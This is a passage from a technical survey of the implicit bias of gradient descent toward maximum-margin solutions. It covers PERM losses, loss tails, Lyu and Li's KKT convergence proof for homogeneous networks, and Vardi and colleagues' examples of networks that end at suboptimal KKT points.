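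Earlier multi-class results covered only cross-entropy. Ravi, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data*, extend the theorem to PERM losses. A loss is PERM if relabelling the classes rearranges the losses in the same way, and if the loss on an example depends only on the differences u_k between the correct class's score and each of the other scores. Cross-entropy is a PERM loss because it equals log(1 + Σ exp(−u_k)), and so are Σ exp(−u_k) and Σ log(1 + exp(−u_k)). Ravi and colleagues define an exponential tail for PERM losses and prove that if a loss has this tail and is convex, smooth and strictly decreasing, gradient descent converges in direction to the K-class SVM for almost all separable datasets. *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Multiclass Data* (2026) also uses PERM losses in its multi-class analysis.

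### The effect of an intercept

Most linear classifiers have an intercept b and predict the sign of w·x + b. With a constant 1 appended to every input, the theorem still applies, and the weights and intercept together converge in direction to the solution of this problem:

minimise ‖w‖² + b² subject to y_n (w·x_n + b) ≥ 1 for every n

The b² term can change the solution. For two points on the number line, −1 with label −1 and 5 with label +1, the textbook SVM gives w = 1/3 and b = −2/3, which puts the boundary at 2, halfway between the points. With the b² term, the solution is w = 1/2 and b = −1/2, which puts the boundary at 1. The textbook solution is also feasible in the second problem, but its w² + b² is about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the solution with the b² term.

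The limit also depends on the ratio between the learning rates of different parameters, such as the intercept and the weights, though not on the overall step size. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) treats training with separate learning rates for the weights and the intercepts by appending a constant of 1/√ρ instead of 1. The intercept then learns 1/ρ times as fast as the weights, and the penalty on it becomes ρb². In the example above, the boundary moves back to the midpoint once the intercept learns at least twice as fast as w.

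### Why the tail of the loss matters

Support vectors come to dominate the gradient only if the loss falls fast enough. With the exponential loss, the ratio between the gradient coefficients of two examples grows without limit as the weights grow, unless their margins are equal. With the loss 1/q, where q is an example's signed output, the coefficient is 1/q². An example with twice the signed output of another therefore has a quarter of its coefficient, however large the weights are. As a result, every example continues to influence the direction of the weights, and duplicating an example increases its influence.

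*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) gives a dataset that shows how much this can reduce the margin. It has many copies of (0.1, 0.1) and a single copy of (0.6, −0.8), all with label +1. The largest possible margin is 0.136, however many copies there are. With the loss 1/q, the limiting direction has a margin of 0.078 if there are 100 copies and only 0.0096 if there are 10,000, because the copies keep pulling the weights towards (1, 1), which misclassifies the single point. With an exponential-tailed loss, the copies affect only the residual, as in the earlier example with 100 copies of (0.5, 1.5).

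Ji and colleagues derive this from a more general result about the regularisation path. In its constrained form, the path traces the weight vector with the lowest training loss among those of length at most B, as B grows, and it does not depend on any training algorithm. They prove that for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, if the training loss has no minimum and the step size is small enough, gradient descent and the regularisation path converge to the same direction whenever either converges. Losses with exponential tails always lead to the maximum-margin direction, while losses with polynomial tails lead to a direction that may have a poor margin. Ji and colleagues also construct a convex loss that alternates between exp(−q) and 1/q over longer and longer stretches, for which the direction never converges.

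Nacson and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, losses without an exactly exponential tail also lead to the SVM solution if they fall faster than every power of q. They prove that, within a broad family of such losses and for a fixed step size, the margin converges fastest with an exponential tail. Tails that fall faster than exponentially don't speed up convergence because their gradients vanish sooner.

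### The precursor in boosting

Researchers had found a similar implicit bias in the 1990s in AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple classification rules into a weighted vote. AdaBoost amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss, changing only one weight at each step. According to Ji and colleagues, Schapire and co-authors showed in 1997 that AdaBoost achieves positive margins, and Zhang and Yu (2005) and Telgarsky (2013) proved that it reaches the maximum margin with suitably chosen steps. That margin uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

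Gradient descent and coordinate descent converge to different directions even on a single training example at (2, 1) with label +1. The gradient is always parallel to (2, 1), so gradient descent converges to that direction, which has the largest Euclidean margin. Coordinate descent always updates the first weight, where the slope is steeper, and converges to (1, 0). If the margin is normalised by the L1 norm of the weights instead, it is 2 for (1, 0) and 5/3 for (2, 1).

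### Training a single layer of a network

Soudry and colleagues also apply their theorem to a ReLU network with only one trained layer. They assume that the loss goes to zero and that, after some time, no ReLU input changes sign on any training example. From then on, the output on each training example is a linear function of the trained weights, with fixed features that depend on the other layers and on which ReLUs are active. The layer's weights therefore converge in direction to the SVM solution for those features.

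This solution is optimal only for the pattern of active ReLUs that training reached. A different pattern would give different features and perhaps a larger margin. When several layers train at once, the features change along with the weights, so the output is not linear in the parameters even if the pattern is fixed.

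## Homogeneous networks: the proof that training reaches a KKT point

The proof for linear classifiers compares the weights with a fixed SVM solution, but this comparison no longer works when the features change during training. Lyu and Li instead prove that a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the training loss is low enough, and they use this to show that the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point.

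### What the theorem assumes

For gradient flow, the theorem has four assumptions:

1. For each input, the model's output is a locally Lipschitz function of the parameters (near any point, it changes at a bounded rate), and the chain rule of calculus holds along the training path. Almost every standard network satisfies this, including ReLU networks with their kinks.
2. The model is homogeneous of some degree L > 0.
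3. The loss has an exponential tail.
4. At some time t_0, the training loss is below a threshold. The threshold is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic loss and cross-entropy.

The fourth assumption implies that every example is classified correctly, because a single misclassified example would keep the loss at or above the threshold. Vardi and colleagues paraphrase the theorem with a threshold of 1 for both losses, which is slightly too high for the logistic loss. An example with a signed output of −0.5 is misclassified, but its logistic loss is only 0.97.

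Under these assumptions, the loss tends to zero and ‖θ‖ to infinity. Every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖, rescaled so that the smallest signed output is 1, is a KKT point of the max-margin problem. A limit point is a direction that the path comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. If the direction converges, there is only one. The theorem does not require a particular width, depth or starting point, but it does not guarantee that training will reach the threshold. An independent proof from the same year, by Nacson, Gunasekar and others, assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the direction converges.

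### The smoothed margin

The normalised margin itself can fall during training. Suppose gradient flow starts at w = (3, 3) on the earlier dataset, which has 100 copies of (0.5, 1.5) and one copy of (1.5, 0.5). These weights point in the SVM direction, where the normalised margin has its maximum value of √2. The 100 copies dominate the gradient and pull the weights away from that direction, so the margin falls before it recovers.

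For the exponential loss, Lyu and Li define the smoothed margin as

γ̃(θ) = log(1/ℒ(θ)) / ‖θ‖^L

The loss is at least as large as its largest term, exp(−min q_n), and at most N times as large. Taking logarithms gives

γ̄ − (log N)/‖θ‖^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ γ̄

where γ̄ is the normalised margin. The two margins therefore approach each other as the weights grow. For the logistic loss, the numerator becomes log(1/(exp(ℒ) − 1)). The run from (3, 3) goes as follows.

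| Time t | Training loss | Weight norm | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4.2 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| 45,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.6 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 22.4 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

The normalised margin drops by 14% before it starts to climb back, while the smoothed margin rises throughout.

### Why the smoothed margin never falls

Write ρ for ‖θ‖ and θ̂ for the direction θ/ρ. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the parameters move with velocity

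dθ/dt = exp(−q_1) ∇q_1 + … + exp(−q_N) ∇q_N

The argument is based on comparing two parts of this velocity: a radial part, which points along θ and changes only its length, and a tangential part, which is perpendicular to θ and changes only its direction.

1. Euler's identity, ∇q_n·θ = L q_n, gives the radial part. The inner product of the velocity with θ is LS, where S = Σ exp(−q_n) q_n. The radial speed is therefore LS/ρ, and log ρ grows at the rate LS/ρ².
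2. No single term exp(−q_n) exceeds ℒ, so every q_n is at least log(1/ℒ). Hence S ≥ ℒ log(1/ℒ), which is positive because ℒ < 1. The norm therefore always increases after t_0.
3. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed. By Pythagoras, this is the squared radial speed plus the squared tangential speed.
4. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/ℒ) − L log ρ. Its first term grows at a rate equal to the squared speed divided by ℒ log(1/ℒ), which by line 2 is at least the squared speed divided by S. The radial share of this is (LS/ρ)²/S = L²S/ρ². By line 1, that is exactly the rate at which L log ρ grows, so the two cancel.

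Only the tangential share remains:

d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ (tangential speed)² / S ≥ 0

The smoothed margin therefore never falls after t_0, and it rises strictly whenever the direction of the weights is changing.

This also explains why the loss must go to zero. Since γ̃ stays at or above its value at t_0, ρ^L is at most log(1/ℒ)/γ̃(t_0). The radial speed alone then gives

−dℒ/dt ≥ L² γ̃(t_0)^(2/L) ℒ² (log(1/ℒ))^(2−2/L)

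The right side is positive at any fixed loss between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot level off there and must go to 0. Because the loss is positive at all finite weights, the norm of the weights must then go to infinity.

### From slow turning to the KKT conditions

The next step is to replace time by s = log ρ, which increases steadily after t_0 and goes to infinity. In terms of s, the inequality becomes

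d(log γ̃)/ds ≥ L ‖dθ̂/ds‖²

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalised margin of any direction, which is finite. The left side therefore has a finite integral over the whole run, and so does ‖dθ̂/ds‖². Since s tends to infinity, there are arbitrarily late times at which the direction turns arbitrarily slowly relative to s.

At such a moment the KKT conditions nearly hold. The ratio of tangential to radial speed, ‖dθ̂/ds‖, is the tangent of the angle between θ and its velocity, so when it is small, θ is nearly parallel to the velocity. The velocity is a combination of the gradients ∇q_n with positive coefficients exp(−q_n), so θ is nearly such a combination, as stationarity requires. Examples whose signed outputs are well above the minimum have exponentially smaller coefficients, so their multipliers are close to zero.

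To make "nearly" precise, Lyu and Li use approximate KKT points. Rescale θ so that its smallest signed output is 1. It is an (ε, δ)-KKT point if there are multipliers λ_n ≥ 0 with

‖θ − Σ λ_n ∇q_n(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λ_n (q_n(θ) − 1) ≤ δ for every n

They show that ε can be a constant times the square root of (1 minus the cosine of that angle), and δ a constant times 1/log(1/ℒ). For any limit point of the direction, there are arbitrarily late times when the direction is close to it. The direction moves by at most a fixed amount per unit of s, so it stays close for a short interval of s, and somewhere in that interval the angle is small. Repeating this at later times gives a sequence of increasingly accurate approximate KKT points that converges to the limit point. By a 2013 theorem of Dutta and co-authors, the limit of such a sequence is an exact KKT point if the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition holds,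 which homogeneity ensures.

The model Φ = vwx with the single example x = 1 and label +1 can be checked by hand. Under gradient flow, v² and w² grow at the same rate, so w² − v² stays constant, at 15 if training starts from (v, w) = (1, 4). With only one example, the smoothed and normalised margins are the same, and the inequality above is an equality.

| Squared norm | (v, w) | Training loss | Normalised margin | Angle between θ and its velocity |
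|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | (1, 4) | 0.018 | 0.235 | 62° |
| 30 | (2.74, 4.74) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.433 | 30° |
| 60 | (4.74, 6.12) | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.484 | 14° |

The angle tends to zero and the margin to ½, which is the global maximum for this model.

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) follows the same steps for mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient flow, and arrives at a problem that minimises a different measure of the parameters' size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) also uses approximate KKT points, but for networks that are not exactly homogeneous.

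### Why convergence of the direction needed its own proof

Lyu and Li's argument bounds the integral of the squared turning speed, but this does not bound the total angle turned. If the direction turns at speed 1/s, for example, the squared speed has a finite integral, but the total angle grows like log s. The direction could then circle forever, more and more slowly.

Lyu and Li construct a model in which this happens, based on a known counterexample in optimisation called the Mexican hat function. The model has three parameters x, y and z, and every training example has the same signed output. Let r and φ be the polar coordinates of (x, y)/‖θ‖. The normalised margin depends only on r and φ. It has its maximum value of 1 everywhere on the circle r = 1, and the surface leading up to that circle has a spiral ridge. If gradient flow starts on the curve

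φ = 1/(1 − r²)

it stays on this curve while r tends to 1. At r = 0.9, φ is 5.3 radians, which is less than one turn. At r = 0.99, the path has made 8 turns around the origin, and at r = 0.999 it has made 80. The margin approaches its global maximum, but the direction never settles, and every point on the circle is a limit point. The model is homogeneous and has derivatives of every order away from the origin, so smoothness alone does not rule out this behaviour.

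Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule it out by also assuming that the model is definable. Definable functions belong to a class that mathematicians designed to exclude endless oscillation, so the sine function on the whole real line is not definable. The class can include polynomials, the exponential function, and anything built from them by finitely many algebraic operations, compositions, maxima and minima. This covers ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers, as well as the logistic and cross-entropy losses.

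Ji and Telgarsky prove that, for definable homogeneous models with the exponential or logistic loss and the same loss threshold as before, the curve traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The direction θ/‖θ‖ therefore converges, and so does the normalised signed output q_n/‖θ‖^L for every training example.

Their proof uses the rise in the smoothed margin γ̃ to bound the length of the curve. Let a be the limit of γ̃. For some increasing function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0, the length added over any period late in training is at most a constant times the decrease in Ψ(a − γ̃). The remaining length is therefore at most that constant times the current value of Ψ(a − γ̃), which is finite. Earlier theorems of this kind, which grew out of a conjecture by René Thom, did not allow both ReLU kinks and the exponential function, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory.

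They also show that if the gradients ∇q_n are locally Lipschitz, the angle between θ and its velocity tends to zero as training time goes to infinity, not just along a chosen sequence of times. This result does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the kinks, but it does cover the Mexican hat model. The velocity can therefore line up with the weights even when the direction of both keeps changing.

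Later papers usually combine the two results into the theorem that gradient flow on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point once the loss is low enough. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses this combined theorem for two-layer ReLU networks.

The convergence result now has a much more general counterpart in *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026), which proves that for every continuously differentiable definable function, every gradient flow path turns through a finite total angle. The theorem assumes neither homogeneity nor separable data, so it applies to networks with biases and skip connections if the activation and loss are definable and continuously differentiable. ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable, so they still require Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. The paper also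 shows that definability is essential, since the conclusion fails for some analytic functions. The theorem shows that a limiting direction exists but doesn't connect it to the margin.

### Finite steps and kinks

For ordinary gradient descent, which takes finite steps as real training does, Lyu and Li prove the same conclusions with a slightly different smoothed margin, provided that the outputs are twice continuously differentiable away from the origin and the learning rate is small enough. The differentiability condition excludes ReLU networks. On a smooth function, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss by a predictable amount, but no such guarantee was available near a kink.

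Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, extend the theorem to ReLU networks trained with a constant step size, using either the full dataset or random batches. They prove that the direction of the weights approaches the set of critical points of the normalised margin on the unit sphere. With gradients from the Clarke subdifferential, these correspond exactly to Lyu and Li's KKT points. The step size can be arbitrarily large, even though stochastic methods on functions with kinks usually need shrinking steps. Here the gradient decays while the norm of the weights grows, so the steps shrink by themselves when measured on the sphere, and the change in direction at step k is at most of order k^(−c) for some c > 0.

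But their theorem assumes that the normalised margin stays above some positive number from some step onwards, which is stronger than assuming perfect classification at a single moment. Under gradient flow this follows because the smoothed margin never decreases, whereas a random batch or a step across a kink could in principle make the network misclassify examples again. They also prove convergence only to the set of critical points, not to a single direction.

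### How fast the loss falls and the weights grow

For gradient flow, or for gradient descent with a constant learning rate, Lyu and Li show that

- the loss is of order 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)),
- the norm is of order (log t)^(1/L).

When L = 1, these are the rates for linear models, 1/t for the loss and log t for the norm. Deeper networks reach low losses with much less weight growth because their signed outputs scale with ‖θ‖^L. In a four-layer network, going from t = 10⁶ to t = 10¹² doubles log t but multiplies the norm by only about 2^(1/4), or 1.19.

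The proof gives only weak guarantees for finite times because it measures progress in log ‖θ‖. Lyu and Li show that gradient flow passes through an (ε, δ)-KKT point while log ‖θ‖ is in an interval that starts at order log(1/δ) and has length of order 1/ε². Since ‖θ‖^L is of order log t, the resulting bound on training time grows like exp(exp(c/ε²)) for some constant c. Actual runs can be much faster. In the two-weight example above, the angle shrinks like 1/log t, so the time needed grows only like exp(c/ε).

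Lyu and Li's experiments, from 2019, illustrate how slow the process is with a constant learning rate. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with biases only in the first layer so that the network was homogeneous. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, it fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then rose slowly, to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. (In these experiments they divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms, a version to which their monotonicity proof also applies.)

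They then set the learning rate to α divided by the current average loss, to compensate for the shrinking gradient. After an epoch in which the loss fell, they raised α by 15%. If the loss did not fall, they lowered α by 7% and repeated the epoch. The losses became too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they tracked the logarithm of the loss.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
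|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold and was still rising when the loss was far below what ordinary training reaches. This agrees with the theorem, although the network had ReLU-type kinks and was trained on random batches, which the theorem did not cover at the time. We can't tell how close the network came to the best possible margin, because nobody knows what that is for this network and dataset. The larger margin made the network harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the images, but test accuracy fell slightly.

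### Where the proof stops

A bounded quantity that never falls must converge, but it may converge to a value below its maximum. For example, suppose a model with parameters x and y has a single training example, on which its signed output is max(x, 2y), the function from problem (b). If gradient flow starts at (2, 0.5), x is larger than 2y, so the gradient of the output is (1, 0). Only x grows, and y stays at 0.5. The loss tends to zero, and the normalised margin rises from 0.97 towards 1. Every conclusion of the theorem holds, but the direction (0, 1) has a margin of 2. To reach that direction, training would first have to pass through directions with smaller margins, which is impossible because the normalised margin never falls.

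The example also shows where the proof that KKT points of the SVM are optimal fails for a nonlinear model. The proof needs ∇q_n(θ)·u ≥ 1 for every feasible point u, which holds in a linear model but not in general. Here θ = (1, 0) and u = (0, ½) both have a signed output of 1, but ∇q(θ)·u is zero. The proof therefore gives no lower bound on the length of u, which is half that of θ.

Lyu and Li note that gradient descent can easily miss the global optimum unless the model satisfies further assumptions, and that a guarantee of reaching KKT points may be the most one can prove at this level of generality. Wei and co-authors had proved that, for homogeneous networks, the regularisation path, which consists of global minimisers of the penalised loss, approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Lyu and Li take this as a hint that gradient descent may do the same, and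 for some kinds of network it does. But gradient flow follows the local slope from its starting point, so it need not stay near those minimisers.

### An SVM in the network's own final features

Although a KKT point may not maximise the margin over all parameters, it does solve a related SVM problem exactly. Let θ* be a KKT point of a smooth homogeneous model, and let h_n = ∇Φ(θ*; x_n) be the gradient of the output on example n with respect to the parameters. These vectors are the tangent features of the training inputs. Keep them fixed and consider the linear classifier w·h_n, whose SVM problem is

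minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_n w·h_n ≥ 1 for every n

Lyu and Li prove that the solution is w = θ*/L. The proof is short:

1. By Euler's identity, y_n (θ*/L)·h_n = q_n(θ*), which is at least 1. So θ*/L is feasible.
2. Dividing the stationarity condition for θ* by L gives θ*/L = Σ (λ_n/L) y_n h_n, with non-negative coefficients.
3. A coefficient is positive only if q_n(θ*) = 1, in which case the corresponding SVM constraint holds with equality.

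These are the KKT conditions of a convex problem, so θ*/L is its unique global optimum. The same argument works for ReLU networks with suitable vectors from the Clarke subdifferential. In the model Φ = vwx, for example, the KKT point (1, 1) has the tangent feature (1, 1). The shortest vector whose dot product with (1, 1) is at least 1 is (½, ½), which equals θ*/L with L = 2.

This optimality holds only for the features at the end of training. Other parameters give different features, which may allow a larger margin. For max(x, 2y), each of the three KKT points solves the SVM problem defined by its own tangent feature. At (1, 0) the feature is (1, 0), and the shortest w with w·(1, 0) ≥ 1 is (1, 0). At (0, ½) the feature is (0, 2), and the solution is (0, ½), which has twice the normalised margin of (1, 0). Even the kink (1, ½), which is not a local optimum, solves the SVM problem for the feature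 (0.8, 0.4).

Lyu and Li's corollary concerns the tangent features that the network has learned by the end of training. Neural tangent kernel theory instead studies very wide networks whose tangent features hardly change from their initial values.

Two experiments compared trained networks with SVMs on their tangent features. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) found that the SVM had a considerably lower test error than the network for much of training, but that the network eventually matched it. In *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021), AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, was trained on 128 images until its features had converged. A maximum-margin classifier on the final features then had the same test error as the network. The corollary predicts both results, but equal error rates are weak evidence that two classifiers are the same, and the second experiment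 used a very small training set. Neither experiment tested whether a different set of features would have allowed a larger margin.

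## Networks that end at a KKT point that is not optimal

In the example with max(x, 2y), gradient flow ended at a KKT point with half the best possible margin, but people don't normally train classifiers of that form. Vardi and colleagues found the same behaviour in several small networks of standard types, in some cases with a single training example.

How much a suboptimal KKT point matters depends on which starting points lead to it and whether a small disturbance would make training leave it. Both vary greatly between examples.

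### A neuron that never activates

Take a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons and no biases:

Φ(θ; x) = v_1 max{0, w_1·x} + v_2 max{0, w_2·x}

The training examples are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose neuron 1 starts with a positive output weight v_1 and is active on both examples, while neuron 2 is inactive on both.

1. Neuron 2 outputs zero on every example, so the gradient with respect to w_2 and v_2 is zero. Both keep their initial values for the whole of training.
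2. The examples pull the first coordinate of w_1 in opposite directions, and the one with the smaller output pulls harder. This coordinate therefore never exceeds its initial size. Both examples pull the second coordinate upwards, and it grows without limit.
3. Gradient flow keeps v_1² − ‖w_1‖² constant, so v_1 grows along with w_1.
4. Dividing by ‖θ‖ removes everything that stays bounded. What remains is v_1 and the second coordinate of w_1, in equal amounts.

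After rescaling, the limit is w_1 = (0, 2) and v_1 = 2, and all of neuron 2's weights are zero. Both signed outputs are 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1, and the squared norm is 8. A multiplier of 2 on each example satisfies the KKT conditions.

It is much cheaper to give each example its own neuron. To produce an output of 1 on a single input x, a neuron needs a squared norm of at least 2/‖x‖, which it achieves when w points along x and has the same length as v. Both inputs have length √17/4, so two such neurons have a total squared norm of 16/√17, or about 3.88. Vardi and colleagues don't calculate this optimum, but a short argument confirms it. The sum of a neuron's outputs on the two examples is at most v‖w‖ times the length of the sum of the inputs on which it is active. That length is √17/4 for one example and only ½ for both, because the first coordinates cancel. Since v‖w‖ is at most ½(v² + ‖w‖²), adding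 up the neurons gives

q_1 + q_2 ≤ (√17/8) ‖θ‖²

The left side must be at least 2, so no feasible network of this type has a squared norm below 16/√17, however many neurons it has. Training reaches a normalised margin of 0.125, while the best possible value is 0.258.

The gap can be as large as we like. With inputs (1, a) and (−1, a), the single neuron needs a squared norm of 2/a, while two neurons need 4/√(1 + a²). The ratio is

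√(1 + a²) / (2a)

which is 2.06 at a = ¼ and about 50 at a = 0.01. (Above a = 1/√3, where the angle between the inputs drops below 120 degrees, one neuron is the better choice.) Vardi and colleagues note that the gap is unbounded as the two inputs approach opposite directions.

The two networks also compute different functions. The network that training approaches outputs 4 times the second coordinate when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Lowering the second coordinate of a training input by 0.25 therefore brings its output to zero. In the network with one neuron per example, a training input has to move by at least 1.03 to reach zero output.

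The limit is not even a local optimum. To show this, Vardi and colleagues bring neuron 2 slightly to life and let neuron 1 shrink in return:

| | w_1 | v_1 | w_2 | v_2 | Signed outputs | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKT point | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 8 |
| Nearby point | (0.005, 1.98) | 2 | (−0.141, 0) | 0.141 | 1 and 1 | 7.96 |

Neuron 2 adds 0.04 to the squared norm but reduces neuron 1's contribution by about 0.08. Any smaller nonzero version of neuron 2 also gives a net reduction. The output of neuron 2 is a product of v_2 and w_2, which are both zero at the KKT point, so the reduction is second-order and the KKT conditions, which are first-order, do not detect it.

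Gradient flow cannot make this trade. At any finite time, neuron 2 still has its initial weights, which point away from both examples, so it receives no gradient. Its weights are close to zero only relative to those of neuron 1. A random disturbance would help only if it were large enough to turn neuron 2 until it became active. So training can be stuck even though the limiting direction is not a local optimum.

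Vardi and colleagues note that the required starting conditions occur with constant probability under standard random initialisation, and that small changes to the inputs do not affect the result. They don't give the probability, but we can work it out from the angles. The vectors w_1 that are active on both examples form a wedge 28 degrees wide, and w_2 has to lie in the opposite wedge. If every direction is equally likely, each vector has a 7.8% chance of falling in its wedge. Multiplying these probabilities, halving for the sign of v_1 and doubling because the neurons can swap roles gives about 0.6%. The true failure rate is somewhat higher, because a second neuron with a negative output weight may start active and become inactive during training.

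This configuration quickly becomes very unlikely as the network gets wider. With ten neurons, the chance that nine start inactive and the tenth starts active on both examples with a positive output weight is about 4 in 100 billion. The example proves that no general theorem can guarantee even a local optimum, but it is poor evidence of how often wide networks fail to reach one.

Before this result, Lyu, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) had described suboptimal KKT points of two-layer networks. According to Vardi and colleagues, gradient flow cannot reach the KKT point in the 2021 construction for ReLU networks from any starting point, so it was still unknown whether training ever ends at a suboptimal one.

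### A weight that starts at exactly zero

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input coordinate by one weight per layer and adds up the results. With two layers and the single training example (1, 2), labelled +1, the signed output is

q = a_1 b_1 + 2 a_2 b_2

where a and b are the weights of the two layers. Vardi and colleagues start training at a = b = (1, 0). The gradient with respect to a_2 is proportional to b_2, and the other way round, so both stay at zero and only the first coordinate grows. The rescaled limit is a = b = (1, 0), with a squared norm of 2. But the second coordinate of the input is twice as large, and using it alone, with a_2 = b_2 = 1/√2, gives a squared norm of 1. The normalised margin is therefore ½ instead of 1.

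This limit is not a local optimum either. Setting both layers to (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the signed output at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 2 − ε. The network also computes a different function from the optimal network. For two-layer diagonal networks, minimising the norm of the parameters is equivalent to minimising the L1 norm of the resulting linear classifier. Training ends at the classifier (1, 0), which has an L1 norm of 1, but (0, ½) also satisfies the constraint and has an L1 norm of only ½.

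Unlike the inactive neuron, this failure needs an exact coincidence. Suppose the two layers start equal, with weight r on the first coordinate and s on the second. They stay equal, and under gradient flow with the exponential loss

dr/dt = exp(−q) r and ds/dt = 2 exp(−q) s

The relative growth rate of s is always twice that of r, so s/r² is constant. As the weights go to infinity, so does s/r, and the direction converges to the global optimum from any non-zero starting value of s. If the layers are unequal, the sum a_2 + b_2 grows at the rate 2 exp(−q) while the difference a_2 − b_2 shrinks at the same rate, so training fails to use the second coordinate only if a_2 + b_2 is zero at the start. With random initialisation from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero.

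The escape can be extremely slow, though. Consider two starting points in the same direction, (r, s) = (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01).

| Signed output q | Training loss | Margin from (1, 0.1) | Margin from (0.1, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Both runs have a limiting margin of 1. In the first, the two coordinates become equal only when the loss is about 10⁻¹³⁰, after a training time of around 10¹²⁷. The second run starts with weights ten times smaller, so they must grow by a larger factor to reach the same loss, which gives the second coordinate more time to overtake the first. A KKT point that almost every run eventually leaves can still determine the classifier obtained in practice.

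### A local optimum that training does not leave

Adding a third layer changes the outcome. With the same training example, (1, 2), and three equal layers, the signed output is q = r³ + 2s³, and gradient flow gives

dr/dt = exp(−q) r² and ds/dt = 2 exp(−q) s²

The relative growth rates of r and s are now in the ratio r to 2s, so they depend on the weights. If r starts more than twice as large as s, it grows faster in relative terms, so r/s keeps increasing. The two equations can be solved exactly, and 1/s − 2/r stays constant.

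Starting from r = 1 and s = 0.4, the constant is 0.5, so s levels off at 2 as r goes to infinity, and the direction converges to the first coordinate axis. Starting from r = 1 and s = 0.6, s goes to infinity while r levels off at 6. Starting from r = 1 and s = 0.5, the ratio of r to s never changes.

These three outcomes correspond to the three KKT points of the problem, apart from changes of sign.

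| Weights (r, s) in each layer | Squared norm | Normalised margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.794) | 1.89 | 0.385 | global optimum |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.192 | local optimum only |
| (0.928, 0.464) | 3.23 | 0.172 | not a local optimum |

A run in which the first coordinate dominates ends with exactly half the best margin. Moving from (1, 0) to the global optimum while keeping q at 1 would first require raising the squared norm from 3 to at least 3.23, because a small weight s in each of three layers adds 3s² to the squared norm but only 2s³ to the output. In the two-layer network, both additions are proportional to s², so using a larger input coordinate increases the output for a given norm however small its weights are.

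Because there is only one training example, the normalised margin never falls during gradient flow with the exponential loss, so a run that gets close enough to the direction (1, 0) cannot cross the barrier, even if its layers are not exactly equal. This failure is not rare, at least in a network this small. If the layers are equal and r and s start as the absolute values of two independent draws from the same normal distribution, r is more than twice s about 30% of the time.

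The example is a variant of one that Vardi and colleagues use for diagonal networks with three or more layers. They take the input (1, 1) and start all weights at 1. By symmetry, the two coordinates stay equal, and training converges to a KKT point that is not a local optimum. For three layers, its squared norm is 3.78, while a solution that uses a single coordinate has a squared norm of only 3. All the neurons have non-zero inputs, so inactive neurons do not cause the failure. Changing the input to (1, 2) moves the balance point to r = 2s, with a local optimum on one side of it and the global optimum on the other.

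They also give a ReLU network with a local optimum that is not global. The training set adds a third example, (0, −1), again labelled +1, to the pair (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). Neuron 1 starts at w_1 = (0, 3) with v_1 = 3, and neuron 2 at w_2 = (0, −2) with v_2 = 2. Neuron 1 then fits the first two examples and neuron 2 fits the third, which leads to a squared norm of 10. If neuron 1 instead fits only (1, ¼) and neuron 2 fits the other two, a squared norm of 5.14 is enough. But neuron 2 would have to turn a long way before it became active on (−1, ¼), and a small turn brings no benefit.

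### Kinks, shared weights and single layers

In the first two failures, some neuron ends with zero weights. Trained networks often have no such neurons, so Vardi and colleagues asked whether the failures disappear when every neuron has non-zero weights in the limit. They disappear for two-layer linear networks without shared weights, but not for ReLU networks.

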